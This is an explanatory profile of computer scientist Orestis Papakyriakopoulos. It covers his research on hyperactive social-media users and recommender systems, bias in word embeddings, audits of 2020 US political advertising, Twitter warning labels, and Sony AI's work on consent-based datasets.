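# Orestis Papakyriakopoulos: career and research, from a TU Munich doctorate to Professor of Societal Computing

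## Education and doctoral research at TU Munich

Orestis Papakyriakopoulos is a computer scientist who studies how algorithms affect politics and how AI systems can treat people fairly. Since 2024 he has been Professor of Societal Computing at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), where he also earned his doctorate. In between, he worked at Princeton University, where he studied subjects including political advertising in the 2020 US election, and at Sony, where he worked on how to build datasets responsibly.

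Papakyriakopoulos started out as a civil engineer. His 2019 *Curriculum Vitae* gives geotechnical engineering as the core of his Athens diploma, and the oldest entries in the Technical University of Munich's *Publications*, a list of his papers and talks up to July 2019, concern foundation piles under load. His master's degree then covered social computing and theories of power. The university's profile page, *Prof. Dr. Orestis Papakyriakopoulos*, lists his later posts. A journal article accepted in March 2021 gives his Princeton address.

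| Date | Study or post |
|---|---|
| 2007–2013 | Diploma in civil engineering, National Technical University of Athens |
| 2013–2016 | M.A. in philosophy of science and technology, TUM |
| From February 2017 | Research associate in political data science, TUM |
| February–May 2019 | Visiting scholar, MIT Media Lab |
| 2020 | Doctorate, TUM |
| In post by March 2021 | Postdoctoral researcher, Center for Information Technology Policy, Princeton |
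| Before 2024 | AI research scientist, Sony |
| Since 2024 | Professor of Societal Computing, TUM |

### From German social media to social machines

In 2017 he took up a post in the political data science group of Simon Hegelich, who supervised his doctorate. The group collected political discussions from German social networks and built tools to analyse them. In one early project, its members applied machine learning to the data people leave on these networks to see whether a party could identify small groups of voters to target with tailored messages.

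Papakyriakopoulos's closest collaborator there was Juan Carlos Medina Serrano, a fellow doctoral candidate. Medina Serrano's dissertation, *Multiplatform Analysis of Political Communication on Social Media* (2021), lists thirteen peer-reviewed papers, all co-authored by Papakyriakopoulos. Medina Serrano describes one of them, *Dancing to the Partisan Beat* (2020), which the two wrote with Hegelich, as the first analysis of political communication on TikTok. It examined how Democratic and Republican users in the United States interacted with each other, with particular attention to the "duet", a feature that lets a user answer someone's video with another video alongside it.

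Papakyriakopoulos's 2019 CV lists the doctoral topic as influence and manipulation in German social media and their implications for the German political system. The 2020 dissertation has a broader title, *Political Machines: Machine learning for understanding the politics of social machines*, which mentions neither Germany nor manipulation. "Social machine" is Tim Berners-Lee's term for a system in which people and algorithms interact, such as a social network or a search engine. Jürgen Pfeffer and Hegelich examined the dissertation.

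His talks and travels from those months suggest how his research broadened. In December 2018 he presented "Vectors against Social Discrimination" in Cologne with Hegelich and Fabienne Marco, extending his work to prejudice in language. At MIT the following spring, he used language processing to look for social bias in the US media, and he later published on the subject with the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman. By then he was studying what algorithms learn from people's data as well as who manipulates platforms, and two papers from 2020 addressed the newer question in different ways.

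### Hyperactive users and the recommender system

*Campaign 4.0* (2017), an article in TUM's research magazine *Faszination Forschung*, used figures from Hegelich to report that people posted five million tweets about German politics every day and that some individual Facebook accounts had posted 15,000 comments against refugees. Such accounts are extreme cases of what the Munich group called hyperactive users.

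*Distorting Political Communication* (Papakyriakopoulos, Shahrezaye and colleagues, 2019) defined a hyperactive Facebook user as one who is "over-proportionally active in relation to the mean". The researchers sorted German political parties' posts and the comments beneath them by subject, using a geometric topic model, which treats each text as a point in a space of word frequencies and recovers topics from the shape the points form. This let them compare what hyperactive users and other users wrote about. They concluded that hyperactive users became opinion leaders and also set the content of the discussions. The comments therefore gave a distorted picture of what the public thought.

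The 2019 paper ended with a warning that algorithms might copy this distortion. Papakyriakopoulos, Medina Serrano and Hegelich tested this possibility in a longer article, published in 2020 in the journal *Online Social Networks and Media*. The journal gave the article its best paper award for 2023, which the Technical University of Munich announced in its *News and Events* on 22 January 2024.

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees. One standard technique, collaborative filtering, starts with a table with a row for every user, a column for every post, and an entry r wherever a user has reacted to a post. The algorithm gives each user a list of numbers p and each post a list q, and adjusts them until the product p·q is close to the recorded entries, usually by minimizing the sum of (r − p·q)². It then uses p·q to predict future reactions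 and recommends the posts with the highest predictions.

The problem is that the sum has one term for each interaction, not one for each person. In an invented network of 100 people, 99 like two posts each and the last one likes 200. The table holds 398 likes, just over half of them from one person, whose behaviour therefore carries about as much weight in the fit as that of the other 99 combined. Posts that the heavy user likes end up with similar numbers, whether or not anyone else sees a connection between them, and an ordinary user who liked one of these posts will start to receive the others. If the ordinary user clicks on them, the clicks go into the table for the next round of training.

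To find out whether this happens in practice, the three authors built simulated political networks and trained two kinds of recommender on them, collaborative filtering and deep learning models. They ran the models with and without accounting for hyperactive behaviour, varying both the input data and the method, and the suggestions users received changed. They then placed hyperactive accounts at chosen points in the network, as an attacker would, and succeeded in steering the recommendations.

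That is good evidence of a weakness in common methods, but weaker evidence about Facebook. The networks were simulated, the effect was strong only for specific types of recommender, and an outsider could not check how Facebook's own ranking treated an account with thousands of comments.

Later research has mostly supported the first half of the argument, that a very active minority can influence what others see and do. Tudorașcu-Dobre (2025) studied Facebook during Romania's 2024 European election campaign and found that hyperactive accounts made up to 45% of the shares of some posts. That study used a fixed threshold for hyperactivity, four or more shares of the same post by one account, so its figure is not directly comparable with the Munich group's. On Community Notes, the system in which users of X write and rate corrections to posts, the most active raters also tend to be the most politically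 polarized, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026). This matters because the verdicts of a crowd-rated system depend on who chooses to rate.

The closest thing to a causal test is a Facebook field experiment reported in *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026). The researchers paid to show posts, each with two comments from real users, to people who had not seen the posts before. The comments changed how this new audience engaged. The effect was largest in conservative areas, where opposing comments substantially raised interactions and click-through rates. In progressive areas, the estimates were small and imprecise. The experiment bears on the claim about opinion leaders but does not test what a recommender learns from them.

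### Bias in word embeddings

Recommenders learn from clicks and likes, while other systems learn from text. In the text-based systems, Papakyriakopoulos was interested in distortion from prejudice in the language itself. In January 2020, he presented *Bias in word embeddings* with Hegelich, Medina Serrano and Marco at a conference in Barcelona on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

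A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Papakyriakopoulos and his coauthors used GloVe, which counts how often each pair of words occurs close together, then chooses the numbers so that multiplying two words' lists gives roughly the logarithm of that count, after an adjustment for how common each word is. If a body of text mentions nurses mostly alongside women, the numbers for "nurse" will be close to the numbers for "woman". The list doesn't record who wrote the sentences, or whether they were describing a hospital or mocking a stereotype.

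The technologist Adrian Colyer's summary of *Bias in word embeddings* sets out the procedure. The authors trained one set of embeddings on the whole of German Wikipedia and another on Facebook and Twitter content about Germany's six main parties, then lined up the two sets in a common space so that they could compare them. For a given concept c, they measured

bias(c) = d(c, man) − d(c, woman)

where d is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers. Zero means no lean. A positive result means that the concept lies nearer to "woman", and the size of the number gives the strength of the lean. German needed an extra step, because most nouns for occupations come in a male and a female form (*Lehrer* and *Lehrerin* for a teacher). The authors therefore represented such a concept by the pair of words. They applied the same kind of comparison to Germans and foreigners,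 and to heterosexual and homosexual people.

The results followed familiar patterns. Nursing and secretarial work were associated with women, and policemen and commanders with men. Words such as charm, passion and cooperation were associated with Germans, while immigration, law and crime were associated with foreigners. Homosexuality had negative associations and heterosexuality positive ones. Wikipedia contained stronger stereotypes than social media despite its sober tone, while social media contained stronger prejudice against groups.

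To test whether bias in the embeddings affects a working program, Papakyriakopoulos and his colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a word's embedding whether the word was positive or negative. They then gave it first names typical of nine groups: German, Turkish, Polish, Italian, Greek, French, US American, Russian and Arabic. Names have no sentiment, so an unbiased classifier should score them all at about zero. This one rated German names positively and foreign names negatively, although nobody had trained it to judge nationalities. Differences between men and women in the embeddings also carried over to the classifier unchanged.

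Papakyriakopoulos and his co-authors tried to remove the bias in two ways. The first method corrects the embeddings before the classifier is trained. It finds the sentiment direction, which runs from bad to good in the embedding space. For each word that should be neutral, it subtracts the part of the embedding that lies along this direction. The second method leaves the embeddings unchanged and corrects the trained classifier, a linear model that separates positive from negative words with a flat boundary. It rotates that boundary until it is perpendicular to the sentiment direction.

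Both methods reduced the bias, but correcting the classifier worked much better than cleaning the embeddings. Cleaning deals only with the listed words and the direction chosen for removal, so the classifier can still learn the same prejudice from other associations between the vectors. *Bias in word embeddings* calls correction at the classifier "a much better and safer methodology". The test covered only one simple type of classifier, and a deep network has no single flat boundary to rotate in the same way.

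A team at Google had found a related problem a year earlier. In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) examined software that predicts a person's occupation from text. They found that the usual ways of removing bias from embeddings could make the final classifier more biased, because removing noise let information about gender reach the classifier more clearly. They also found that a fairly small adjustment fixed this, so their result is evidence against careless correction of embeddings more than against the whole approach. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) still say in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* that it is unclear which aspects of bias a widely used family of these methods removes, and how much damage the methods do in the process.

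The Munich paper also used biased embeddings to detect sexism. Papakyriakopoulos and his coauthors gathered comments from the Facebook pages of German parties, half of them sexist and half not, and trained neural networks to classify them. The networks did better when the bias in their embeddings more closely resembled the bias in the comments. The best version started from embeddings trained on sexist comments and reached an accuracy of 92%, compared with 50% for guessing. However, this figure comes from test comments in which every word had an embedding. Sexist comments also presumably make up well under half of those on a real party page, so false alarms would be a larger share of what such a filter flags there.

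### The political machines framework

Both studies trace how human behaviour shapes an algorithm, which in turn affects other people. *Political machines* (Papakyriakopoulos, 2021), an article in *AI & Society* that shares its main title with the dissertation, tries to provide a common vocabulary for describing such effects. It starts from the premise that most research examines one part of a social machine at a time, whether the law, the algorithm or the users, and so misses how a change in one part affects the others.

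The framework is based on influence. Political theorists disagree about what counts as politics. Harold Lasswell defines its study as the study of influence, while Michel Foucault finds power in every social relation, including the family. Papakyriakopoulos agrees with Foucault that power is this widespread and with Lasswell that it is a coercive form of influence. He reasons that every interaction in a social machine has a political side because people and algorithms constantly influence each other. He therefore uses the new name "political machine" to stress that no interaction in the system is neutral.

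He divides influence into five categories:

- **Symbolic influence** works through words, colours and other signs. A sign-up form that offers some genders and omits others tells people who counts.
- **Political conduct** is action with a conscious political motive, such as a party's personalised advertising or a network of fake accounts that spreads misinformation.
- **Algorithmic influence** comes from an algorithm's structure and predictions. Hiring software influences the company that uses it, and it also influences the applicants, some of whom will not get the job.
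- **Design** covers the aims and constraints of the people who build a system. A company may tune its recommender to suit its business model.
- **Regulatory influence** comes from law, which limits what the other four can do.

The Munich studies fit this scheme fairly well. A hyperactive account campaigning for a party is political conduct, its effect on other people's recommendations is algorithmic influence, and the choice to count interactions instead of people is a design decision.

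The article presents two cases of its own. In 2019 YouTube made a design decision to reduce users' exposure to alt-right videos, and implemented it with an algorithmic change that excluded such videos from its recommendations. Viewing fell on YouTube, and consumption of such content also fell on Reddit and Twitter, which had changed nothing, so YouTube's decision had altered political behavior on two other companies' sites. The second case is Facebook's advertising service. In the United States, campaigns could target people by the political preferences that Facebook had inferred for them. Campaigns in Europe wanted much the same thing, but they could not do this because the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data for political purposes.

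To describe such chains, Papakyriakopoulos borrows from cybernetics, the study of systems through feedback, communication and control. Cybernetics describes what a thing does rather than what it is made of, so a voter and a ranking algorithm can appear in the same diagram. In 1953 the philosopher Hans Jonas criticized this approach for assigning goals to objects that may have none and reducing social life to mechanism. If the objects have no goals, the description is empty, because the only purposes in it are the ones the researcher put there.

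Papakyriakopoulos accepts the criticism as valid but denies that it invalidates the framework. He replies that ignoring what the parts are made of simplifies a system enough to study it, and that the framework is a tool that needs other theories to yield real knowledge. On the researcher's purposes, he argues that all knowledge comes from some standpoint and that a designer who wants to reform a system has to bring purposes to it anyway.

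The reply defends the framework only as a way to organise research and does not rebut Jonas's point about explanation. In the YouTube case, the diagram arranges the events neatly, but the evidence that viewing fell on three platforms came from a separate empirical study, without which nobody could have drawn the arrows. If every interaction is political, from the colour of a button to a disinformation campaign, researchers and regulators can't use the word to decide where to look first, and the five categories sort influences by kind without ranking them by size. According to the article itself, the full extent of symbolic influence is practically impossible to measure. The article also says that the framework had so far dealt only with past events, and that researchers would have to try it on interventions still under way to learn whether it can predict anything.

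Papakyriakopoulos writes in the article that the owners of platforms and the designers of algorithms have the most control in most political machines, while states have little and individuals are the most passive participants. He wanted researchers to go beyond describing this arrangement and work out principles for "civic machines", systems that serve the public interest. He now leads the Civic Machines Lab at TUM, according to Mozilla's *Orestis Papakyriakopoulos*.

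## Princeton: audits of political advertising and US political media

The Munich study of hyperactive users relied on simulated networks because outsiders could not examine Facebook's own ranking. At Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Papakyriakopoulos instead used records that platforms publish. His main project there, with his colleagues at the center Christelle Tessono, Arvind Narayanan and Mihir Kshirsagar, was an algorithm audit of political advertising in the 2020 US presidential election. In an algorithm audit, outsiders use an algorithmic system's outputs or published data to test how it treats people or content.

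Online advertising had become a large part of American campaigning by 2020. In 2008, the first major digital campaign spent about $20 million on it, or 0.4% of all campaign money, according to *How Algorithms Shape the Distribution of Political Advertising* (Papakyriakopoulos, Tessono and colleagues, 2022). In the 2020 election cycle, campaigns spent more than $2.8 billion on the major platforms, about 20% of their budgets.

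A campaign that buys an online ad only partly controls who sees it. The campaign chooses criteria such as age, gender and location, and on Facebook it can also supply a list of people or request a "look-alike" audience that resembles them. The platform's algorithm then determines which users see the ad and how much each showing costs, based on competing ads and the platform's information about its users. The Princeton team wanted to know how much of this process the public could reconstruct.

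### Ad libraries and three standards for disclosure

An ad library is a public archive in which a platform lists political ads with partial data on cost, reach and audience. Facebook and Google opened theirs in 2018, when they faced the prospect of regulation such as the Honest Ads Act, a bill in the US Congress. The bill had not become law by the time of the audit, so the researchers had no legal standard for online ads and drew up three of their own:

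- **The platforms' own aims.** Facebook said that its library would make political ads more transparent and advertisers more accountable.
- **Broadcasting rules.** American radio and television stations must keep public files on who bought political airtime and at what rate. Regulators check that a station does not favor one candidate by charging a rival more or limiting the rival's reach.
- **What advertisers themselves know.** Platforms already give their customers detailed figures on cost, impressions and targeting, so they could give the public the same.

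The team then collected ads from the two months before the election, along with political videos from TikTok, which did not allow political ads.

| Platform | Material collected | Period in 2020 | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 749,556 ads from 803 advertisers | 1 September–4 November | Ranges for cost and impressions; age, gender and state of the people who **saw** each ad |
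| Google and YouTube | 117,607 ads from 490 advertisers | 1 September–4 November | Ranges for cost and impressions; age, gender and location that the advertiser **targeted** |
| TikTok | 2,690,923 videos from over 61,000 creators | 1 September–15 October | Views, likes, shares and warning labels |

The ads came only from advertisers who had spent at least $100,000. These ads made up 65% of the political ads on Facebook in that period and 83% of those on Google, but the sample leaves out small local campaigns. Facebook offered researchers more detailed data under special agreements. The team turned the offer down, partly because Facebook had not assured them that they could publish freely and because they wanted to judge what an ordinary citizen could find out.

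The main difficulty, shown in the table's last column, was that Facebook's library reported who saw an ad but not whom the campaign had tried to reach, while Google's did the reverse. Neither library showed how an algorithm had turned a campaign's choices into an audience.

### Testing the libraries

The campaigns probably targeted their Google ads more narrowly than Google's ad library showed. The researchers first took the ad libraries at face value, which suggested that the campaigns did little microtargeting. On Google, Biden's campaign had targeted only 3% of its ads by age and 1% by gender, and Trump's campaign had hardly used either. But the researchers also found 1,724 Spanish-language ads on Google, most with no demographic targeting and sent to places without large Hispanic populations. Few campaigns would pay to show Spanish ads to people who mostly don't read Spanish, so the campaigns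 had probably used criteria that the library left out, such as the topic of the page on which the ad appeared.

To check this more generally, the researchers opened advertising accounts and set up four dummy ads. One targeted the whole United States on Google, one targeted women aged 25 to 34 in Pennsylvania on YouTube, and two were set up on Facebook, one for the whole country and the other for women in California. For budgets from $10 to $1 million, they recorded the lowest and highest number of impressions the platform predicted, which gave them a plausible range of prices for each audience. If a real ad with the same disclosed audience fell outside that range, something the library did not show had probably affected its price.

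On Facebook, 14% of the ads seen by women in California fell outside the range, as did over 27% of those seen across the country. The figures for Google and YouTube were lower, at about 2% and 13%, but the test was less sensitive there because Google published brackets instead of exact numbers. An ad that reached 500 people for $5 and one that reached 9,000 for $90 both appeared as "up to 10,000 impressions" and "up to $100", so an 18-fold difference in reach was not visible.

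Those two ads both cost one cent per impression, but the brackets can also hide differences in price. An ad with 500 impressions for $90 would look identical to one with 9,000 impressions for $5, though each impression cost 324 times as much. Since the test is meant to detect unusual prices, the true mismatch on Google could be much larger than the researchers could measure.

The mismatches are limited evidence of hidden targeting because the researchers set up the dummy ads at a different time from the election, and ad auction prices change with demand. Heavy competition in the last weeks of a presidential race could push a real ad outside the range even if the library had listed every targeting criterion. The team called this part of the analysis illustrative, not definitive. It does show that a citizen with the public data could not tell hidden targeting from an ordinary change in price.

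### Different prices for Biden and Trump

The team next used regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others fixed. For Facebook, the outcome was impressions per dollar, and the factors were the viewers' age, gender and state and the campaign that placed the ad. Gender made no difference. Impressions cost more for viewers under 25 or over 55, and were most expensive in Massachusetts, Rhode Island and Washington, DC.

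Trump's campaign also paid more per impression than Biden's. The team's 2022 summary for Princeton's blog, *New Study Analyzing Political Advertising on Facebook, Google, and TikTok*, gives about 18 impressions per dollar for Trump and 27 for Biden. These figures match the two campaigns' terms in the regression, so the gap of roughly nine impressions per dollar is more meaningful than either figure alone. On Google, where the researchers had to use a cruder model because of the brackets, Biden's campaign paid more.

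A television station that charged two candidates different rates for the same airtime would have to justify this to the regulator, but it isn't clear that Facebook or Google did the equivalent. The campaigns may have bid differently or chosen audiences that differed in ways the ad libraries did not record. The opposite results on the two platforms also don't suggest a shared political preference. The regression shows a price difference that the disclosed data cannot explain, but it does not prove that anyone intended it.

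Finally, the researchers looked for ads that ran on both platforms, to combine Google's data on targeting with Facebook's data on viewers. They found 35 image designs and 72 video designs that the campaigns had used on both. Biden's video ads, which his campaign had not targeted by gender on Google, reached a Facebook audience that was on average 45% male and 53% female, close to the makeup of Facebook's American users at the time.

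The result for age was different. Trump's campaign had set no age limits on a group of image ads on Google, but on Facebook 21% of the ads' audience was aged 45 to 54, an age group that made up only 7% of users by the outside estimate the team used. The researchers attributed the gap to Facebook's algorithm. However, their method assumes that a campaign chose the same audience on both platforms, which they acknowledged was a strong assumption. Trump's staff may instead have asked Facebook to show the ads to older voters.

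### Removed ads and political influencers

The audit also covered moderation. Facebook marked the ads it had removed, while Google deleted the content of removed ads from its archive, so the team copied the archive repeatedly during the campaign and again in January 2021 to identify what Google had deleted. Google had removed 13.3% of the political ads on its network, YouTube 4.5% and Facebook 1.2%. Many had already reached a large audience, and the removed Facebook ads alone had generated about 200 million impressions.

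Campaigns often place the same ad many times, so the researchers could check whether platforms moderated identical ads consistently. They found 11,549 ads that stayed up although the platform had removed at least one identical ad. This happened with 75% of the ad designs that Google had moderated, 65% of those on YouTube and 51% of those on Facebook. On all three platforms, the copies that stayed up generated more impressions than the ones that were removed.

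This is the audit's most solid result because it doesn't depend on assumptions about prices or audiences, but it doesn't show that each decision was a mistake. Facebook could also disable an ad if the advertiser had not completed its authorization process, so two ads with the same content may not have broken the same rules. The platforms did not publish why or when they removed an ad, so outsiders could not tell an error from a justified difference.

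TikTok had no political ads to remove, but it had a lot of other political content. The team followed 96 political influencers, 40 Democratic and 56 Republican, and found that six had direct links to political NGOs and two to political action committees, which raise and spend money for US elections. Another 18 were asking for donations, and neither the links nor the requests appeared in any ad library.

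TikTok attached a notice linking to election information to 243,440 videos, about 48% of those with the political hashtags the team had searched for. As expected, hashtags such as #biden and #vote strongly predicted the notice. Videos by popular creators were less likely to carry it, for less obvious reasons.

### Recommendations and later changes in the rules

The Princeton team concluded that the libraries met none of the three standards. They recommended that a US federal agency create a single database of political ads for all platforms, with one identifier for each advertiser and a common definition of political advertising that includes paid influencers. Platforms would have to disclose full targeting and audience data, explain how their algorithms set prices and reach, and say when and why they removed an ad.

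The European Union has since adopted some of these ideas. Under a regulation that has applied in full since 10 October 2025, political ads must state who paid for them, what they cost and which audience they target, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Kroeber-Riel (2024), in *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, announced that Google would stop serving such ads in the EU because it considered the law's definition too broad to apply reliably. Meta, Facebook's owner, stopped on 6 October 2025 and called the requirements "unworkable" in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025). Google's transparency tool also stopped showing seven years of earlier political ads from 27 countries, as 404 Media reported in *Google Just Removed Seven Years of Political Advertising History from 27 Countries*,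 although Google's *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025) had promised that past election ads would remain public. In October 2026 the Commission opened a pilot of a shared repository much like the one the Princeton team had wanted, but Meta and Google no longer sell political ads in the EU that it could include.

In the United States, the ad libraries are still running and have improved in some respects. Meta now publishes the criteria that advertisers choose, but only for an advertiser's whole account, and does not reveal who is on the lists that campaigns supply. Campaign Tracker's *Midterms*, an online atlas of advertising in the November 2026 elections, used data from Meta, Google and Snapchat, but had only partial data from Reddit and none from X.

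### News coverage during Trump's rise

Papakyriakopoulos studied how political messages reach voters through the news media as well as through platforms. He had begun the news media work in 2019, while visiting the MIT Media Lab's Center for Civic Media. It led to a 2021 study with Ethan Zuckerman, who had by then moved to the University of Massachusetts at Amherst.

In *The Media During the Rise of Trump*, Papakyriakopoulos and Zuckerman asked whether American news outlets had taken up the subjects and language of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. They used Media Cloud, an open-source archive of online news, to analyze 54,650,532 articles from 900 US outlets between 2013 and 2019. They counted articles containing certain words, such as "immigrant" and "refugee" for immigration, and tested for a sudden change in June 2015, when Trump announced his candidacy.

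Articles on immigration roughly doubled at that point, and articles on identity politics rose by a third. After the election, both trends turned downward. US unemployment and the number of arriving immigrants did not explain the amount of coverage, so the authors concluded that the media had followed Trump's agenda more than events. But the test had no comparison group. The summer of 2015 was also the height of the refugee crisis in Europe, which would have raised the count for "refugee" whether or not Trump had run.

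To measure tone, the two researchers returned to word embeddings, the subject of the Munich paper on bias. They sorted outlets into five groups from left to right and trained a separate model for each group in each of 72 months, 360 in all. For the word w that stood for a social group, they calculated

s(w) = Σ cos(w, a) − Σ cos(w, b)

where a runs through 2,006 positive words and b through 4,873 negative ones, and cos is higher for words with more similar embeddings. They then subtracted the average score of randomly chosen words, to allow for outlets that write gloomily about everything.

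Before Trump's announcement, the score for "Mexican" was about neutral. Afterwards it turned negative, and the drop was statistically significant in every group of outlets except the right-wing ones. "Latino" and related words averaged a positive score over the whole period because they often appeared in articles about food and culture, while "Mexican" appeared in articles about migration, trafficking and cartels. Right-wing outlets were the most negative about minorities in general.

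Negative scores can have causes other than prejudice. Jewish Americans had the most negative score over the full period, and the authors suggested that this was because many of the articles concerned Israel's wars. They also chose to keep articles that quoted Trump because, they argued, printing a politician's words without context helps to spread them. Some of the change in tone may therefore come from quotations of Trump.

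In the last part of the study, Papakyriakopoulos and Zuckerman compared coverage with hate crimes in the 50 states. Reported hate crimes were higher when outlets published more on identity politics and when their tone towards minorities was more negative. The two researchers said that this does not by itself show that one caused the other. There is also less evidence than there appears to be from the 250 observations, because they measured coverage nationally. Every state had the same coverage value in a given year, which left only five different values to compare with the crime figures. Other national changes over those years could have produced the same pattern.

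### Twitter's warning labels

When Trump disputed his defeat in 2020, Twitter attached warning labels to many of his tweets. Papakyriakopoulos studied the labels' effects with the law professor Ellen Goodman. They collected more than 1,200 tweets Trump posted between 30 October 2020 and 8 January 2021, along with nearly 2.4 million replies, according to Nieman Lab's *"Perfect moderation does not exist," but here are some lessons* (2022).

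Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman (2022), in *The Impact of Twitter Labels on Misinformation Spread and User Engagement*, found that the labels made no overall difference to how much people shared tweets or responded to them. Labeled tweets received 36% more likes and 70% more retweets than unlabeled ones, and their median number of replies was 84% higher. But Twitter put its labels mostly on false claims, and they found that the falsity of the tweets better explained the higher engagement.

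The wording of the label did matter. People interacted less with a tweet when its label addressed the same subject, for instance by mentioning "fraud" under a tweet that alleged fraud or a stolen election. Replies were less toxic when the label firmly rebutted the claim, for example by saying that voting by mail is safe, than when it only called the claim disputed. Rebuttals also made people more likely to discuss the tweet's subject. Labels drew in more of Twitter's passive users too, the opposite of the hyperactive minority Papakyriakopoulos had studied in Munich.

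These findings come from one unusual account over ten weeks, and Twitter, not the researchers, chose which tweets to label. Labels that worked on a president's tweets might have no effect on other users' tweets. Papakyriakopoulos told Nieman Lab that he had expected a backlash against the labels but had not found one. He thought platforms should judge moderation partly by whether it gets people to discuss a claim constructively, and he asked them to publish more about their past moderation.

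## Sony AI: how datasets for speech and images should be made

After Princeton, Papakyriakopoulos became a research scientist at Sony AI. He joined its ethics group under Alice Xiang, who trained as a lawyer and statistician and launched the group's research program in 2021. She still directs the group and also heads AI governance for all of Sony, according to Sony AI's *Alice Xiang*.

At Princeton, Papakyriakopoulos had studied platforms from outside, through the records they chose to publish. The Sony group studied the collections of recordings and photographs that companies use to build and test AI models. In *Bias in word embeddings*, he had tried to remove prejudice that a model had already learned, but at Sony he and his colleagues looked for what dataset makers could do before any model learned from their data.

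### Datasheets for speech

A datasheet is a structured document that describes how a dataset was collected, whom it covers and what others may use it for. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues borrowed the idea from the electronics industry. The questions in their datasheet are meant for any kind of data, so they miss much of what matters for speech. Speech software trained on one accent tends to make more mistakes with others, which can cause serious harm when a doctor uses it to take notes or an employer uses it to screen applicants.

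*Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues, 2023) added 28 questions about speech to the original datasheet. Papakyriakopoulos led the work jointly with Anna Seo Gyeong Choi of Cornell University. Many of the questions cover which languages, accents, dialects and speech impairments the dataset contains, how the makers defined them, and how many hours of each there are. Others cover whether people were reading aloud or talking freely, what microphones they used, and whether the transcribers knew the dialect. Makers must also say whether speakers agreed to the release of details about them, such as a disability, and whether names were cut from the audio as well as the transcript. The original datasheet already covered consent to the recording.

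Some of the questions concern harm that dataset makers can cause while trying to improve quality. Poorer neighborhoods tend to be noisier, so discarding noisy recordings may also exclude poorer speakers. Transcribers who don't know African American English make systematic errors when transcribing it, and a model trained on their transcripts will learn those errors.

The team reviewed 178 studies on fairness and diversity in speech technology and 220 speech datasets to choose the questions. Fewer than 10% of the datasets were balanced by gender and age, and only 3% included non-binary speakers. Many lacked information about basic properties, which left users unsure what the data were good for. The team did not want to require every dataset to be balanced, because that would penalize researchers who record rare languages, whose speakers are hard to find.

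The review is good evidence that documentation was poor, but the team did not test whether datasheets lead to better datasets. A dataset's maker can answer all 28 questions truthfully even if the dataset leaves out most dialects. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues accept that the form can only inform an ethical decision. Sony has since adopted the general practice of writing datasheets for its own data. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) documented the company's collection of photographs of people in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*.

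### Photographs of people and the price of consent

Dataset makers usually write a datasheet after collecting the data, when they can adjust their account to fit what they found. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives recommendations to follow before collection. Jerone Andrews, another Sony research scientist, led the work, which combines a literature review with ethical and legal argument. It covers images of people that developers use to test whether software such as a face detector works equally well for everyone. Most such datasets consist of photographs that researchers copied from the web without asking the people in them.

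The paper recommends that dataset makers begin with a written statement of why they need the data, what it should contain and which uses they will allow. Ideally, outside reviewers would approve the statement before collection starts. This makes it harder to use the images in ways that the people in them never agreed to. The paper also advises against testing fairness with datasets built for something else. Of 28 image datasets that researchers used to test fairness between 2014 and 2021, only eight were designed for it.

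They recommend that every identifiable person give explicit consent, after an explanation in plain language, and be able to withdraw it later. A Creative Commons license is not a substitute, because it lifts copyright restrictions on a photograph but does not mean that the person in it consented. An opt-out is also little use to people who don't know they are in the dataset. For children, dataset makers should ask both the guardian and the child, and leave the child out if either refuses.

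To protect bystanders' privacy, they advise dataset makers to remove the whole person from an image instead of only blurring the face, because software can sometimes recognize people from their bodies and clothes. They also recommend replacing the exact location in the image file with a city or country.

For diversity, they want dataset makers to ask people for their age, pronouns and ancestry instead of paying strangers to guess. In one large dataset, annotators could not assign 40% of the people to an age group. Ancestry means the regions a person's forebears came from, which they consider more stable than racial categories that differ between countries and change over time. They also want makers to record the camera, lighting and weather, because a detector's apparent failures on dark skin may be partly due to poor light.

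Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that cost is an objection to their proposals. GeoDE, a set of 62,000 photographs of objects, cost $1.08 per image even though it contained no personal information. At that price, a billion images would cost more than $1 billion, while developers can scrape pictures from the web for far less. Andrews and colleagues suggest that organizations pool their resources in data consortia and that funders move money away from methods that need so much data. In Sony AI's *Navigating Responsible Data Curation Takes the Spotlight at NeurIPS 2023* (2024), Andrews conceded that the expense could favor rich institutions. Xiang argued for gradual improvement, saying that no data would ever be perfectly ethical.

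Sony then tried the approach in practice with the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) presented in *Nature* in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. Papakyriakopoulos, by then at TUM, is one of the paper's 25 authors. FHIBE contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. All were asked for consent, and they can withdraw at any time without losing their payment. The median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage.

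The project confirmed that collecting images with consent is expensive. Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images, or $10.75 each, ten times the price per image of the GeoDE dataset. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. Since little more than a third of the images passed the checks, each usable image cost about $74, not counting the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers on the project. The team admitted in a blog post, *FHIBE*, that it had not expected the recommended practices to be so difficult to apply.

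Even with signed forms, the researchers could not always be sure of consent. They removed 5,855 images because of problems with consent or copyright forms, and another 3,848 because they suspected people of submitting photographs of someone else. They then searched manually for 400 of the remaining participants and found 14 whose pictures were already online. They removed those too, but estimated from the sample that about 3.5% of participants might be suspect. The vendors had paid more for images of people who were hard to recruit, such as older people, which increased the reward for fraud.

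The comparison with other datasets is mixed:

| Dataset | Did the people shown consent? | Share of images from Africa | Visual diversity (Vendi score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHIBE | Yes | 44.7% | 69.6 |
| CCv2 | Yes | 0% | 41.9 |
| COCO | No | 3.0% | 86.2 |
| FACET | No | 2.8% | 93.5 |
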